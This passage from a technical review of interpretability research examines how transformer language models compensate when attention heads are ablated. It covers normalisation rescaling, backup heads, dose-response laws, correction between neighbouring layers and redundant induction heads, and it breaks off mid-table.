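Some self-repair remains even when no later head or neuron can respond, because the final normalisation divides its input vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. If an ablation shortens the vector, the model divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the vector contributes more to the output.

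Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with nothing after it except the normalisation. Let r be the final vector, S its scale factor and u the unembedding direction of the correct token, after absorbing the fixed parts of the normalisation into the weights. Then

logit = u · r / S.

Ablating the head changes the final vector by d and the scale factor to S', so the new logit is u · (r + d) / S'. The first part, u · r / S', equals the old logit multiplied by S/S'. The second part, u · d / S', equals the change in the head's direct effect multiplied by S/S', if one measures direct effects with the original scale factor. Subtracting the old logit gives

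change in logit = (S/S' − 1) · logit + (S/S') · change in direct effect.

Subtracting the change in direct effect as well leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S' − 1) · (logit + change in direct effect).

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation removes that entire effect. If S/S' is 1.02, the first term of the change in logit is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets nearly half of the loss. If S/S' is 1.05, the terms are 0.60 and −0.525, and the logit rises by 0.075, so ablating a head that supports the correct token would appear to improve the model.

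The effect can be this large because the factor multiplies the whole logit, while the loss comes from one head. Rushing and Nanda note that a direct effect above 1 is large in many models, but the logits of two tokens can differ by 10 or more.

However, rescaling cannot return the correct answer to first place, because it multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, apart from fixed biases, and so keeps their order. If an ablation has put "John" ahead of "Mary", a smaller scale factor only widens the gap. Rescaling also changes a logit difference less than it changes a single large logit. A ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.07 to the average difference of 3.56 on the name task.

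Whether removing the head shortens the vector depends on the angle between the head's output and the sum of the other components. If the other components add up to a vector of length 10 and the head's output has length 1, then at an angle of 60 degrees the total has length √(100 + 10 + 1), or about 10.5. Removing the head reduces the length to 10, so the ratio of the old length to the new one is about 1.05. At right angles, the ratio is only 1.005. At 120 degrees, the head's output partly cancels the rest, so removing it makes the vector longer and every logit shrinks by about 5%.

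A head with a large direct effect on the correct token often writes in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, because other components are likely to be predicting the same token. Removing a head aligned in this way shortens the residual stream. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with one from another input, which is unlikely to point the same way and so usually restores little of the lost length.

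Rushing and Nanda tested this on head 11.2 in Pythia-160M. In this model, attention and the MLP in the same layer both read the stream before either writes to it, so only normalisation can respond to a head in the last layer. They ran the model on a million tokens of its training data and selected the 2% on which the head had its largest direct effects. The scale factor fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

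Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it, as in the example with a ratio of 1.05. The size of the effect varies between heads. In GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda found one last-layer head whose zero ablation changed the scale unusually strongly and another for which all three methods changed it by similar amounts.

### How much of the repair comes from rescaling

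Three experiments put numbers on the role of normalisation, but they measure different things.

| Experiment | Intervention | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of one head | Repair by the final rescaling, as a share of the head's direct effect | About 30% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping the output of one or two neurons | Rescaling's share of the change in another neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |
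| Gong and colleagues | Zero ablation of the three name movers | How well a ranking separates known backups from other heads, with normalisation free or fixed | 0.941 when free, 0.983 when fixed |

To get the 30%, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs. They attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalisation and divided that amount by the ablated head's direct effect on the same token. Some ratios were extreme, so they used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects for each head and limited each ratio to between 0 and 100% before averaging. The average was around 30% in many layers of most of the models.

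Because of the cap, the same 30% average could come from very different patterns. Rescaling might restore 30% of the head's direct effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Rushing and Nanda say the second pattern may be partly right, since rescaling often repairs more than the head's whole direct effect. They treat the 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement. The figure is also a share of the head's direct effect, although their paper sometimes describes it as a share of total self-repair.

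Ahmad and colleagues asked language models whether factual statements were true. In each model they had found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They replaced the output of these neurons with the output the same neurons gave on a matching statement of the opposite truth value, and measured how the contributions of other neurons changed. To check the role of rescaling, they recorded the length of the final vector in three of the models.

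One neuron in Gemma 2, for instance, lowered the score for the correct verdict on true statements by 1.42. When Ahmad and colleagues exaggerated the swap to four times its normal size, the neuron raised the score by 1.22, a change of 2.64. The final vector had become longer, so the normalisation multiplied every contribution by 0.926. Rescaling alone would have changed −1.42 to about −1.31, which is 4% of the observed change. The largest share they found was 4.5%, for a neuron in Qwen 2.5 under the same fourfold swap. With a normal swap, the share was never more than 0.6%. In half of their comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change. Rescaling also can't explain why opposition turned into support in all three models, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a contribution's sign.

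This does not refute the 30% figure. A swap replaces the old output with a new one, so the final vector need not become shorter, and an exaggerated swap can make it longer. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deleting a component is different and that deletion experiments should control for normalisation.

The two percentages would differ even if the change in scale were identical. A factor of 1.02 adds 0.24 to a logit of 12, which is about half of a head's direct effect of 0.5. The same factor changes a neuron's contribution of 1.42 by less than 0.03. The 4.5% figure therefore rules out rescaling as the main reason these neurons changed, but it is little help in estimating how much rescaling affects the answer's total logit after an ablation.

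Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling makes heads look like backups. They ablated each head both in the intact model and after removing the name movers, then ranked heads by how much more the model's output changed in the second case. A randomly chosen known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, which rose to 0.983 when the scale factors were fixed.

Fixing the scale reduced growth by an average of 0.014 in the backups and 0.029 in the other heads. Rescaling had therefore added about twice as much growth to the other heads, making the two groups harder to tell apart. In this experiment, normalisation mostly adds background growth to a signal that exists without it. The scores come from changes in the model's whole output, so they do not measure what share of the lost logit difference rescaling restores.

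### Unevenness across heads and tokens

Most early evidence of self-repair came from narrow tasks such as picking the right name or completing a fact. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in general text. In Pythia-1B, they resample-ablated each head in turn on a million tokens from the training data, and ran similar experiments on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only normalisation can cause it.

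The amount varied so much between heads, even within a layer, that no single percentage or layer average describes them. Some heads lost nearly their full direct effect when ablated, while others lost only a small part.

A single head's average can also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed clear self-repair on average, but on some tokens the model compensated for very little of the loss, and on others it compensated for more than the head contributed. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect hardly predicted the change in the logit. This is more surprising for 20.14, which often has a large direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later changes may repair its loss almost completely.

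McGrath and colleagues had found weak correlations after ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time, but this did not give the cleaner results they had hoped for. The most regular response on record is for a whole layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 23 of their Chinchilla model, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the later compensation explained 92% of the variance across factual prompts. The relationship was much weaker for early and very late layers. Some of the regularity may arise because factual prompts are more alike than passages of general text.

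Self-repair probably varies across prompts and tokens because its mechanisms depend on both. Copy suppression requires the predicted token to occur already in the prompt, so it can partly offset the loss of a head that supports "Mary" in one sentence and do nothing in another. The neurons that erase less after a head is ablated differ from token to token. Repair by rescaling grows with the size of the logit and depends on how closely the ablated head's output aligns with that of the rest of the model. Backup heads may respond on some of the same tokens, and a measurement of total self-repair adds all these effects together. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanistic explanation.

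## Whether damage triggers compensation or reveals it

When an experimenter removes the name movers from GPT-2 small, the backup heads add more to the score for "Mary" and the suppressors subtract less. Later heads may depend on the name movers' output all the time, in which case the ablation only makes that dependence visible. The other possibility is that the damage triggers compensation, but it is unclear why training would produce such a reaction, since a model in ordinary use never undergoes an ablation.

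If compensation is a reaction to missing parts, an edit that leaves every head working might not trigger it. If it instead comes from a dependence already present in the undamaged model, it would occur after any change in what the edited head writes.

### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, so that the network cannot rely on any single one. GPT-2 has dropout after its attention and MLP blocks, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this caused it to develop backup heads, which could reduce the errors caused by zeroed activations during training.

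McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in their Chinchilla model, which DeepMind trained without dropout or the related techniques that skip whole layers at random. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. They say this disproves the hypothesis, and the result does rule out dropout as a general explanation, but dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. To find out, someone would have to train two copies of the model, one with dropout and one without, and compare them.

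McGrath and colleagues found this result puzzling because protection against damage that never happens seems to waste parameters. They conjecture that components sometimes break by accident during training, which would favor robustness much as dropout does. They call this "natural dropout" but do not test it.

### Heads that finish an unfinished job

Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation for self-repair that needs no damage during training. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, many layers each take the current residual stream as a rough guess at the final prediction and reduce its error, rather than carrying out a fixed step in a larger computation.

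On this account, an early component in the name task writes a signal that a name needs copying, and several later heads can respond to it. The first of them copies the name and probably also writes something that marks the copying as done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal stays in the residual stream and a later head copies the name instead. The same head would count as primary or backup depending on whether an earlier head had already copied the name.

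Two findings fit this account. Backup heads began to copy names when they received the residual stream from before the name movers, and they copy names in general text without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda also looked for the "done" signal directly, by adding a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads and running the head again. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, adding three times its own output lowered its direct effect, and the reduction grew with the amount added. They call such heads self-repressing. But other heads became stronger when they read their own output, and some did a mixture of both, so only some heads behave as the hypothesis requires.

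Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against this idea. In their informal experience, previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. Circuits with several dependent steps are also hard to reconcile with the idea. For example, an S-inhibition head is useful only if it writes after the duplicate-token heads and before the name movers, so few later heads could do its job. They suggest that some tasks may be too basic or too demanding for many heads to share.

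A later result weakens the first objection slightly. Gong and colleagues removed induction, duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads as well as name movers, then froze other heads one at a time to see how much each had helped. For all four kinds of removed head, the heads whose importance had grown after the removal tended to be the ones that helped. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so this is weak evidence that these mechanisms have backups.

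### States that no input produces

An ablation can put a network into an internal state that no text would produce. Nothing in training determines how the network should behave there, so some apparent repair may have no purpose. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves in some intended sense. They changed their minds after finding that part of the effect comes from the final normalisation, a simple rescaling that happens to offset a loss. They suspect that other cases are equally uninteresting, and they advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most.

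The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. If strange states were the whole explanation, any equally severe disturbance should produce a similar response, and Gong and colleagues tested something close to this. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal shifted the model's output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the probability that a known backup gained more importance than another head fell from 0.94 to an average of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

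A better test would change a head's output only within the range it covers on real inputs. If the compensation persists, unusual internal states cannot be its main cause.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues ran this test with the scale mentioned earlier, from a component's ordinary output (+1) to its output on a partner prompt with the opposite answer (−1). They call a position on the scale a dose. In their true-or-false task, the two statements in each pair differ only in their factual claim.

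Let m be the average of a neuron's activations on the two prompts, and let Δ be its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so that the midpoint m is 4. On the true statement, Δ is −2 and zero ablation gives a dose of −4, which removes the neuron's signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron four times as far from m towards "false" as the false statement does. On the false statement, Δ is +2 and the same ablation gives a dose of +4, so on half of the prompts an ablation meant to delete the neuron's signal strengthens it instead.

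Mean ablation is better on average, with an average dose of 0 over a balanced set of prompts, but its dose still varies. If the neuron barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair, Δ is small and the dose can be large. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues recorded had a magnitude of 5.1. Resample ablation from the same task has roughly even odds of drawing a replacement from a prompt with the same answer, which gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, or from one with the opposite answer, which gives a dose near −1.

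The name movers show the same problem. Mean ablation gave heads 9.6 and 9.9 median doses of almost exactly 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and on 8% for head 9.9. The same procedure can therefore treat two heads very differently.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that uncontrolled doses explain much of the noise in measurements of self-repair. That is plausible for tasks with two opposite answers, but Rushing and Nanda found their noise in general text, where most tokens have no natural partner prompt and nobody has yet measured doses.

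### The dose law

In each model, Ahmad and colleagues set the core neurons, the one or two that carry much of the verdict, to a chosen dose and measured how much a later unit contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced the later unit's activation with its activation on the partner prompt, where the core neurons had the same dose. The unit's contribution, E, is how far this lowered the score of the correct verdict relative to the wrong one. A positive E means that the unit supports the correct verdict.

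Within the natural range from −1 to +1, they found that

E = own + γ × dose.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core neurons are neutral, and γ (gamma) is how strongly its contribution follows them. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay. For one neuron in Mistral 7B, on true statements, "own" and γ are both −0.40. The neuron contributes −0.80 in the undamaged model, −0.40 when the core is neutral, and roughly nothing when the core carries the opposite signal. An experimenter who compared only the undamaged and neutral states would record a repair of 0.40.

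A single ablation can't show whether a unit switches on after damage or responds in proportion to it, because the unit's activity rises in both cases. Partial ablations of increasing strength can, because a unit that switches on would stay at its usual level and then jump, while one that responds proportionally would rise in a straight line.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 units that come after the core neurons in Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The team chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so this ratio may not hold for the rest of the network. A nonzero slope also shows only that a unit responds to the core, and the response may not be linear.

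To test whether the responses were linear, they fitted each line at doses of −1, 0 and +1 and used it to predict the contribution at −½ and +½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This figure mostly reflects units with large responses, so an abrupt switch is unlikely in the units that matter most. But the responses are only approximately linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the contributions at the intermediate doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Past −1 the response levels off and the line overestimates it.

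The weights partly predict how strongly a unit will respond to damage. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction that a core neuron writes matches the directions that the unit reads. The rank correlation between this match and the size of γ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match does not predict the sign of γ. It also correlates about as strongly with how much the unit contributes in the undamaged model, so it may indicate general importance to the task rather than compensation in particular.

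These results all come from one kind of question, with the answer read at a single token. The name task in GPT-2 small provides a second test, using heads that other researchers had already selected. Seven of the ten later heads responded in proportion to the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, all with negative slopes. The steepest were −0.89 for suppressor 10.7 and −0.13 for backup head 11.2.

Two of the other three, backups 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The third was suppressor 11.10, whose contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding mainly to head 10.7, so they controlled the dose of 10.7 along with that of the name movers. The response of 11.10 then became linear and almost four times as steep, with its slope going from −0.07 to −0.27. So a head can look unresponsive because another head is absorbing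 the change.

The weights also support the earlier evidence that the name movers act on later heads through those heads' queries. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope correlated strongly with how well the name movers' output matches a head's query weights (0.82), but not with how well it matches the head's key or value weights.

### One set of heads, two descriptions

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that become active after damage, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as the release of an existing dependence. The two descriptions differ mostly in wording.

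A head can contribute nothing in the undamaged model and still follow the dose law. If "own" is +1 and γ is −1, the head contributes 0 at full dose and 1 at the neutral dose. A suppressor with an "own" of 0 and the same γ goes from −1 to 0. Both contributions rise by 1, and both heads are counterweights in the sense of Ahmad and colleagues. However, the first head replaces a lost contribution, while the second stops cancelling one. The slope, γ, measures how much a unit compensates, but the intercept, "own", is needed to tell which kind of compensation it is.

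"Counterweight" is therefore a misleading name for a backup head. As a group, the backups in GPT-2 small already support "Mary" before any ablation, but their support weakens as the name movers' signal gets stronger.

In the toy model that Gong and colleagues use to define a perfectly dormant backup, the primary path supplies an amount q of the answer and the backup supplies 1 − q. They consider only the cases where q is 1 or 0, but if q can take values in between, the backup's contribution rises linearly as the primary path weakens. The gradual rise they measured in the real backups looks similar.

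The two accounts would truly conflict only if a head did not respond to small changes in the name movers and started working only after a large loss. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and accept that their results do not rule it out.

Head 10.6 is a candidate. Its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, but its slope was close to zero when Ahmad and colleagues varied two of them. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter. Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 free to respond, and they measured a head's effect after later heads had reacted to it. When they repeated their analysis with a different reference output for each head, all ten heads, including 10.6, had reliable slopes.

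The law also predicts a smaller gain than the one measured. The slopes of the six documented backups that Ahmad and colleagues could reach add up to −0.26, so the predicted gain is 0.26 when the name movers' signal becomes neutral. Gong and colleagues measured a gain of 1.11 for all eight backups. Removing a third name mover, using zero ablation, and measuring direct contributions could each explain part of the difference, but no one has shown that the slopes add up to the full repair.

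On present evidence, ablation mostly reveals a dependence that exists in the undamaged model. The response is gradual and occurs within the range of normal activations, so it is neither a switch that damage turns on nor simply a product of abnormal states. But Ahmad and colleagues go too far in claiming that self-repair has a single explanation. Their law describes how units respond, not why training produced the response, and it would also fit iterative inference if the "done" signal varies in strength.

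### Correction between neighbouring layers

If compensation reflects a dependence that exists before any damage, undamaged models should show signs of it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such a sign by measuring the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between neighbouring layers was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. This is far from chance, since two random 4,096-dimensional vectors usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

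The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. It develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of its training, but did show it in the middle layers after 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer causes the next layer's response by scaling the first layer's contribution before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and reducing it weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution completely, the similarity became positive, most strongly in early layers. If the next layer only cancelled what it read, the similarity should have been near zero, because nothing was left to cancel. The positive value suggests that the next layer supplied some of the missing content, as a backup would. They caution that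 complete removal is an unnatural state and that a separate mechanism may be responsible.

The next layer corrects the contribution selectively, cancelling some parts almost completely and strengthening others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a layer writes several possible features and the next one removes those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the right one.

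The exceptions, GPT-2 and Phi, bear on the dropout hypothesis because both have dropout blocks. Patrawala and colleagues think this may be why they lack the pattern. If so, dropout prevents one form of compensation instead of causing it, though two model families are weak evidence. Because GPT-2 lacks the pattern, correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain the backup heads and suppressors on the name task. Newer models may have both this correction and such heads, but experiments on GPT-2 small would not reveal the correction.

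### Recovery from damaged prompts

Models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt and every component is intact. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers in the prompt. The larger model, with ten layers, still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted. The training data contained only correct sequences, so this kind of robustness does not require training on damage.

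Garg and Beck traced the recovery by restoring the original activations at different positions. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from the prediction position. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on question-answering tasks.

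The recovery could come from redundancy in the prompt rather than from anything like a backup head. A sequence of 100 numbers with 40 errors still contains 60 correct ones, which may be enough to work out the rule. Every head could then be performing its usual computation on worse data.

One result points to redundancy among components. Garg and Beck ablated four, six or all eight heads in a single layer while the ten-layer model processed corrupted sequences, and accuracy stayed close to normal. But they averaged the results across layers, which could hide one layer that matters a great deal. The result also doesn't show whether other layers were already doing the same work or changed in response to the ablation.

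Garg and Beck also found a limit similar to the one on the dose law. As they moved a model's internal state from the clean version towards the corrupted one, its output changed almost in proportion when the model recovered, but deviated from proportionality several times more when it failed. In both experiments, behaviour is orderly near normal states and much harder to predict far from them.

### What follows for changing a head

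Someone might edit the name movers in GPT-2 small to copy "John" instead of "Mary". If backups existed only to cover for missing heads, the edit might not activate them, because the name movers would still be writing a name in the usual way. Under iterative inference, the backups would activate if the new output no longer indicated that the task was complete, and these later heads would then copy "Mary". The editor can check this by measuring whether the backups attend more to "Mary" after the edit.

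The dose experiments suggest that unnatural states are not the only cause of the compensation. A dose of −1 replaces the name movers' output with the output they produce on real prompts with the opposite answer, and the later heads still respond.

The dose law also implies that redirecting a head meets about twice as much resistance as neutralising it. Moving name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from +1 to 0 shifts the contribution of suppressor 10.7 by about 0.9 in favour of "Mary", and moving them to −1 shifts it by about 1.8. An editor who measures only the response to neutralising a head will therefore underestimate the response to redirecting it. Testing a few partial swaps first would give a better estimate, as long as the edit stays within the natural range.

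In models with correction between neighbouring layers, the next layer may also remove part of whatever an edit adds. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers who steer models by amplifying a feature sometimes need up to ten times its highest normal value. The correction starts to weaken once a layer's contribution is more than twice its usual size, so a large enough edit can work, but it puts the model in states where its other responses are hard to predict. They propose, but have not yet tested, writing along directions that the next layer does not correct. One can estimate these directions from how that layer responds to small changes in its input.

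## Many induction heads doing the same job

Models usually have several induction heads that are all active in an ordinary run and all raise the score of the same token. This parallel redundancy is easiest to see in a model small enough to test every relevant combination of heads.

### Eight heads in one layer

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers, with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs, to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contains two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image that shows the same character as one of the first two. The labels change at random from prompt to prompt, so the model can get the answer only from the prompt. An induction head in the second layer solves the task by attending from the third image to the label that followed its match and copying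 that label. The trained model reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels.

All eight second-layer heads attended more to the right label than to the wrong one, and head 3 did so most strongly. Singh and colleagues then ablated the heads one at a time. Removing head 3 lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, and removing any of the other seven hardly changed it. On this evidence, even the strongest head is almost dispensable, and the other seven seem to do nothing.

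They then did the reverse and switched off the whole second layer except one head. Head 3 alone reached 98%. Other heads also did well alone, and the more strongly a head favoured the right label, the better it did. Without head 3, the other seven heads together also reached about 98%.

Removing one head measures only what it adds to the other seven, which may already be enough to do the job. Singh and colleagues warn that researchers who only remove heads may wrongly conclude that a head does not perform the function. Keeping one head and removing the rest measures what that head can do alone, but this test would miss a job that takes two heads working together, and it puts the network much further from its normal state.

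Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, which fits the way heads write to the residual stream. But accuracy is a poor test of additivity because it cannot exceed 100%, however many heads contribute to the correct answer.

The redundancy here cannot come from one head responding to the loss of another, because all eight heads are in the same final layer. Removing head 3 therefore leaves the output of the other seven unchanged. The model also developed its spare heads without dropout, like the Chinchilla model that showed self-repair.

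If someone edited head 3 to write the wrong label, the other seven heads would still write the right one, and the answer would depend on whether head 3 or the other seven raised their label's logit more.

Singh and colleagues retrained the model eight times, each time leaving on a different one of its eight second-layer heads and switching off the other seven from the start. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, but later than the full model did, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning. Head 3 learned fastest alone, which may be why it becomes the strongest in the full model. The other heads' speeds alone do not match the order in which they emerge together. Head 1 is the second to emerge in the full model but was the third slowest alone, so the presence of head 3 may help it emerge.

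### Several previous-token heads for each induction head

Heads 1, 2 and 5 in the first layer of the image model act as previous-token heads. Singh and colleagues removed all three while keeping the second layer's values unchanged, so that the removal could affect only the induction heads' attention. Accuracy fell to 70%. When they removed the other five first-layer heads in the same way, accuracy was 99%.

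Ablating the three heads one at a time again gave a misleading picture, in which only head 2 seemed to matter much. Singh and colleagues then kept one head in each layer and tried every pair. All three previous-token heads could support at least one of the strongest induction heads at better than 50%:

- Previous-token head 1 supports induction head 3.
- Previous-token head 2 supports induction heads 1, 2 and 3.
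- Previous-token head 5 supports induction heads 1 and 3.

The best pair, previous-token head 2 with induction head 3, reached 90%. A researcher who traced that pair would have a correct account of only one of the six routes the model can use to solve the task.

### Single-head ablations in small language models

Olsson and colleagues had already removed heads one at a time from small language models, in more than 50,000 ablations over the course of training. They measured in-context learning in its looser sense, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, almost all of this improvement appeared to come from induction heads, and removing most other heads increased the improvement. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the earlier text, so a model that gets worse at using general knowledge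 has more to gain from the earlier text.

Olsson and colleagues held attention patterns fixed during these ablations. In a model without MLPs, each logit is then nearly a sum of separate contributions from the heads, so removing a head is a principled way to measure its contribution. They caution that this does not hold in models with MLPs, where in-context learning becomes a complicated function of which heads are missing. For example, an MLP might use two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so ablating one head at a time would make both seem unimportant. Removing a head might also shift an MLP's input enough to break some of its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role in the task.

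They also note that two heads with similar functions can mask each other's importance because of the rescaling before the logits. They therefore treat their ablations of small models with MLPs as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They did not ablate heads in their largest models.

### Counting induction heads in larger models

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tried to remove induction completely from Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Each of 2,000 test prompts contained random tokens A and B next to each other in filler, and ended with a second A. The score was how often the model's top prediction was B.

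Xu needed three attempts to find a set of heads whose removal left the model unable to do the task. Xu first zeroed the six heads whose output varied most across prompts during training, regardless of the task. Accuracy fell by 43%, even though most of the six attend to the current or previous token and are not induction heads. Zeroing three heads chosen partly for their induction-like attention lowered accuracy by 77%. Finally, Xu checked all 384 heads and zeroed the 11 that gave B at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread over the prompt would. The model then got no prompts right. Only three of the 11 had been in the top 30 of the original ranking by output variation.

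These percentages are less reliable than they look. The intact model was right on only 74 of 2,000 prompts (3.7%), and Xu reports no random control for these three sets. A control matters at such low accuracy because removing random heads can change the result substantially. In Pythia-1B, which starts from 4%, removing random heads from selected layers left accuracy anywhere between 0.65% and 36%, depending on which heads were drawn. Follow-up tests of the heads most likely to be responsible did not reproduce the jump to 36%.

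Xu concludes that larger models spread induction across more, less specialised heads. Pythia-410M has 11 heads above the threshold, compared with six in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, and its strongest head is less than a third as selective. But the trend does not continue at one billion parameters. Zeroing three heads in Pythia-1B removed 94% of its accuracy on the task, and zeroing two of the 256 heads in OLMo 1B removed 95%, although OLMo got only 20 prompts right to begin with.

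Single heads also matter more in these models than in the image model. Removing head 11.14 from Pythia-410M halved accuracy, although the head attends mainly to the first token of the prompt. The difference may be due to how easy the task is. A model that is right 99.99% of the time probably has more support for the correct answer than it needs on most prompts, while a model that is right 4% of the time may be right by such a small margin that losing any contributor changes its answer.

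A clearer case of redundancy comes from a model with 51 million parameters that Xu trained to recall a code word from earlier in a story. Four first-layer heads attend back to the code word. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy from 84% by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or 37 in total. Removing all four together lowered it by 69 points, while removing four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy. The joint removal therefore did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined, the same ratio as for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. Because the four heads share a layer, removing one cannot change what the others do, though it could change what later layers do. When Xu trained the same model from five other random starting points, the top-ranked heads were different each time and mostly in the last few layers, so a list of redundant heads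 from one training run may be useless for another.

Previous-token heads are numerous in larger models too. Xu removed the eight or nine most selective ones together from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Induction accuracy fell to zero in two of them and to 0.3% in the third. In the third model, though, removing random heads from the layers containing its induction heads had much of the same effect, lowering accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%.

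### Removing one, three and more heads from Llama

Performance in Llama-3.1-8B can fall abruptly once enough attention heads are disabled. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to classify another. In one task, strings with a pattern, such as "XHXH", had one meaningless label and strings with no pattern, such as "ZEWF", had another. Two other tasks used pairs of words, where the pattern was a fixed pair of categories, such as a fruit and an animal. The researchers ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how strongly each showed induction attention on repeated random tokens, then set the attention weights of the top heads to zero.

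Removing the top head made little difference. The paper reports that removing three or more lowered the share of patterned strings the model labelled correctly by about 75 to 77 percentage points, and the share of patterned word pairs by 53 to 63. However, almost the same figures appear in its results for removing the top 3% of heads, which is 31 heads, and its conclusion describes a modest loss at 1% and a collapse at 3%. The collapse may therefore require removing many more than three heads.

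Part of the fall also comes from a change in the model's default answer. With the 31 heads removed, the model got 3 to 38 points better at labelling items that had no pattern, as it would if it chose the "no pattern" label more often regardless of the input. Doan and colleagues also found that some outputs became broken text. Removing random heads along with random neurons had almost no effect on patterned items, so the damage depends on which heads are removed. Some models decline more suddenly than others, and Qwen2.5-7B declined more smoothly.

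### A whole community of heads

Ranking heads by their attention finds only those that perform the last step of induction. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, who is not the Wang of the name-mover study, looked for everything connected to them by comparing weights. For an earlier component that writes with matrix W and a later one that reads with matrix R, the strength of the connection is

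C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the directions the earlier component writes most strongly are those the later one reads most strongly. Wang linked pairs of heads with unusually high values and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the linked heads into communities, all without running the model. In GPT-2 small, one of the five communities has 30 heads and includes the five heads that show the most induction on repeated tokens.

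To test the communities, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. The gain from repetition is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, the loss falls from 12.6 to 0.2. The table shows how much of the gain disappeared after mean ablation of different sets of heads. The same-layer control is a random set with as many heads in each layer as the community, and the same-size control is a random set from outside the community. The figure for each control is the median of five draws.

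| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Same-layer control | Same-size control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
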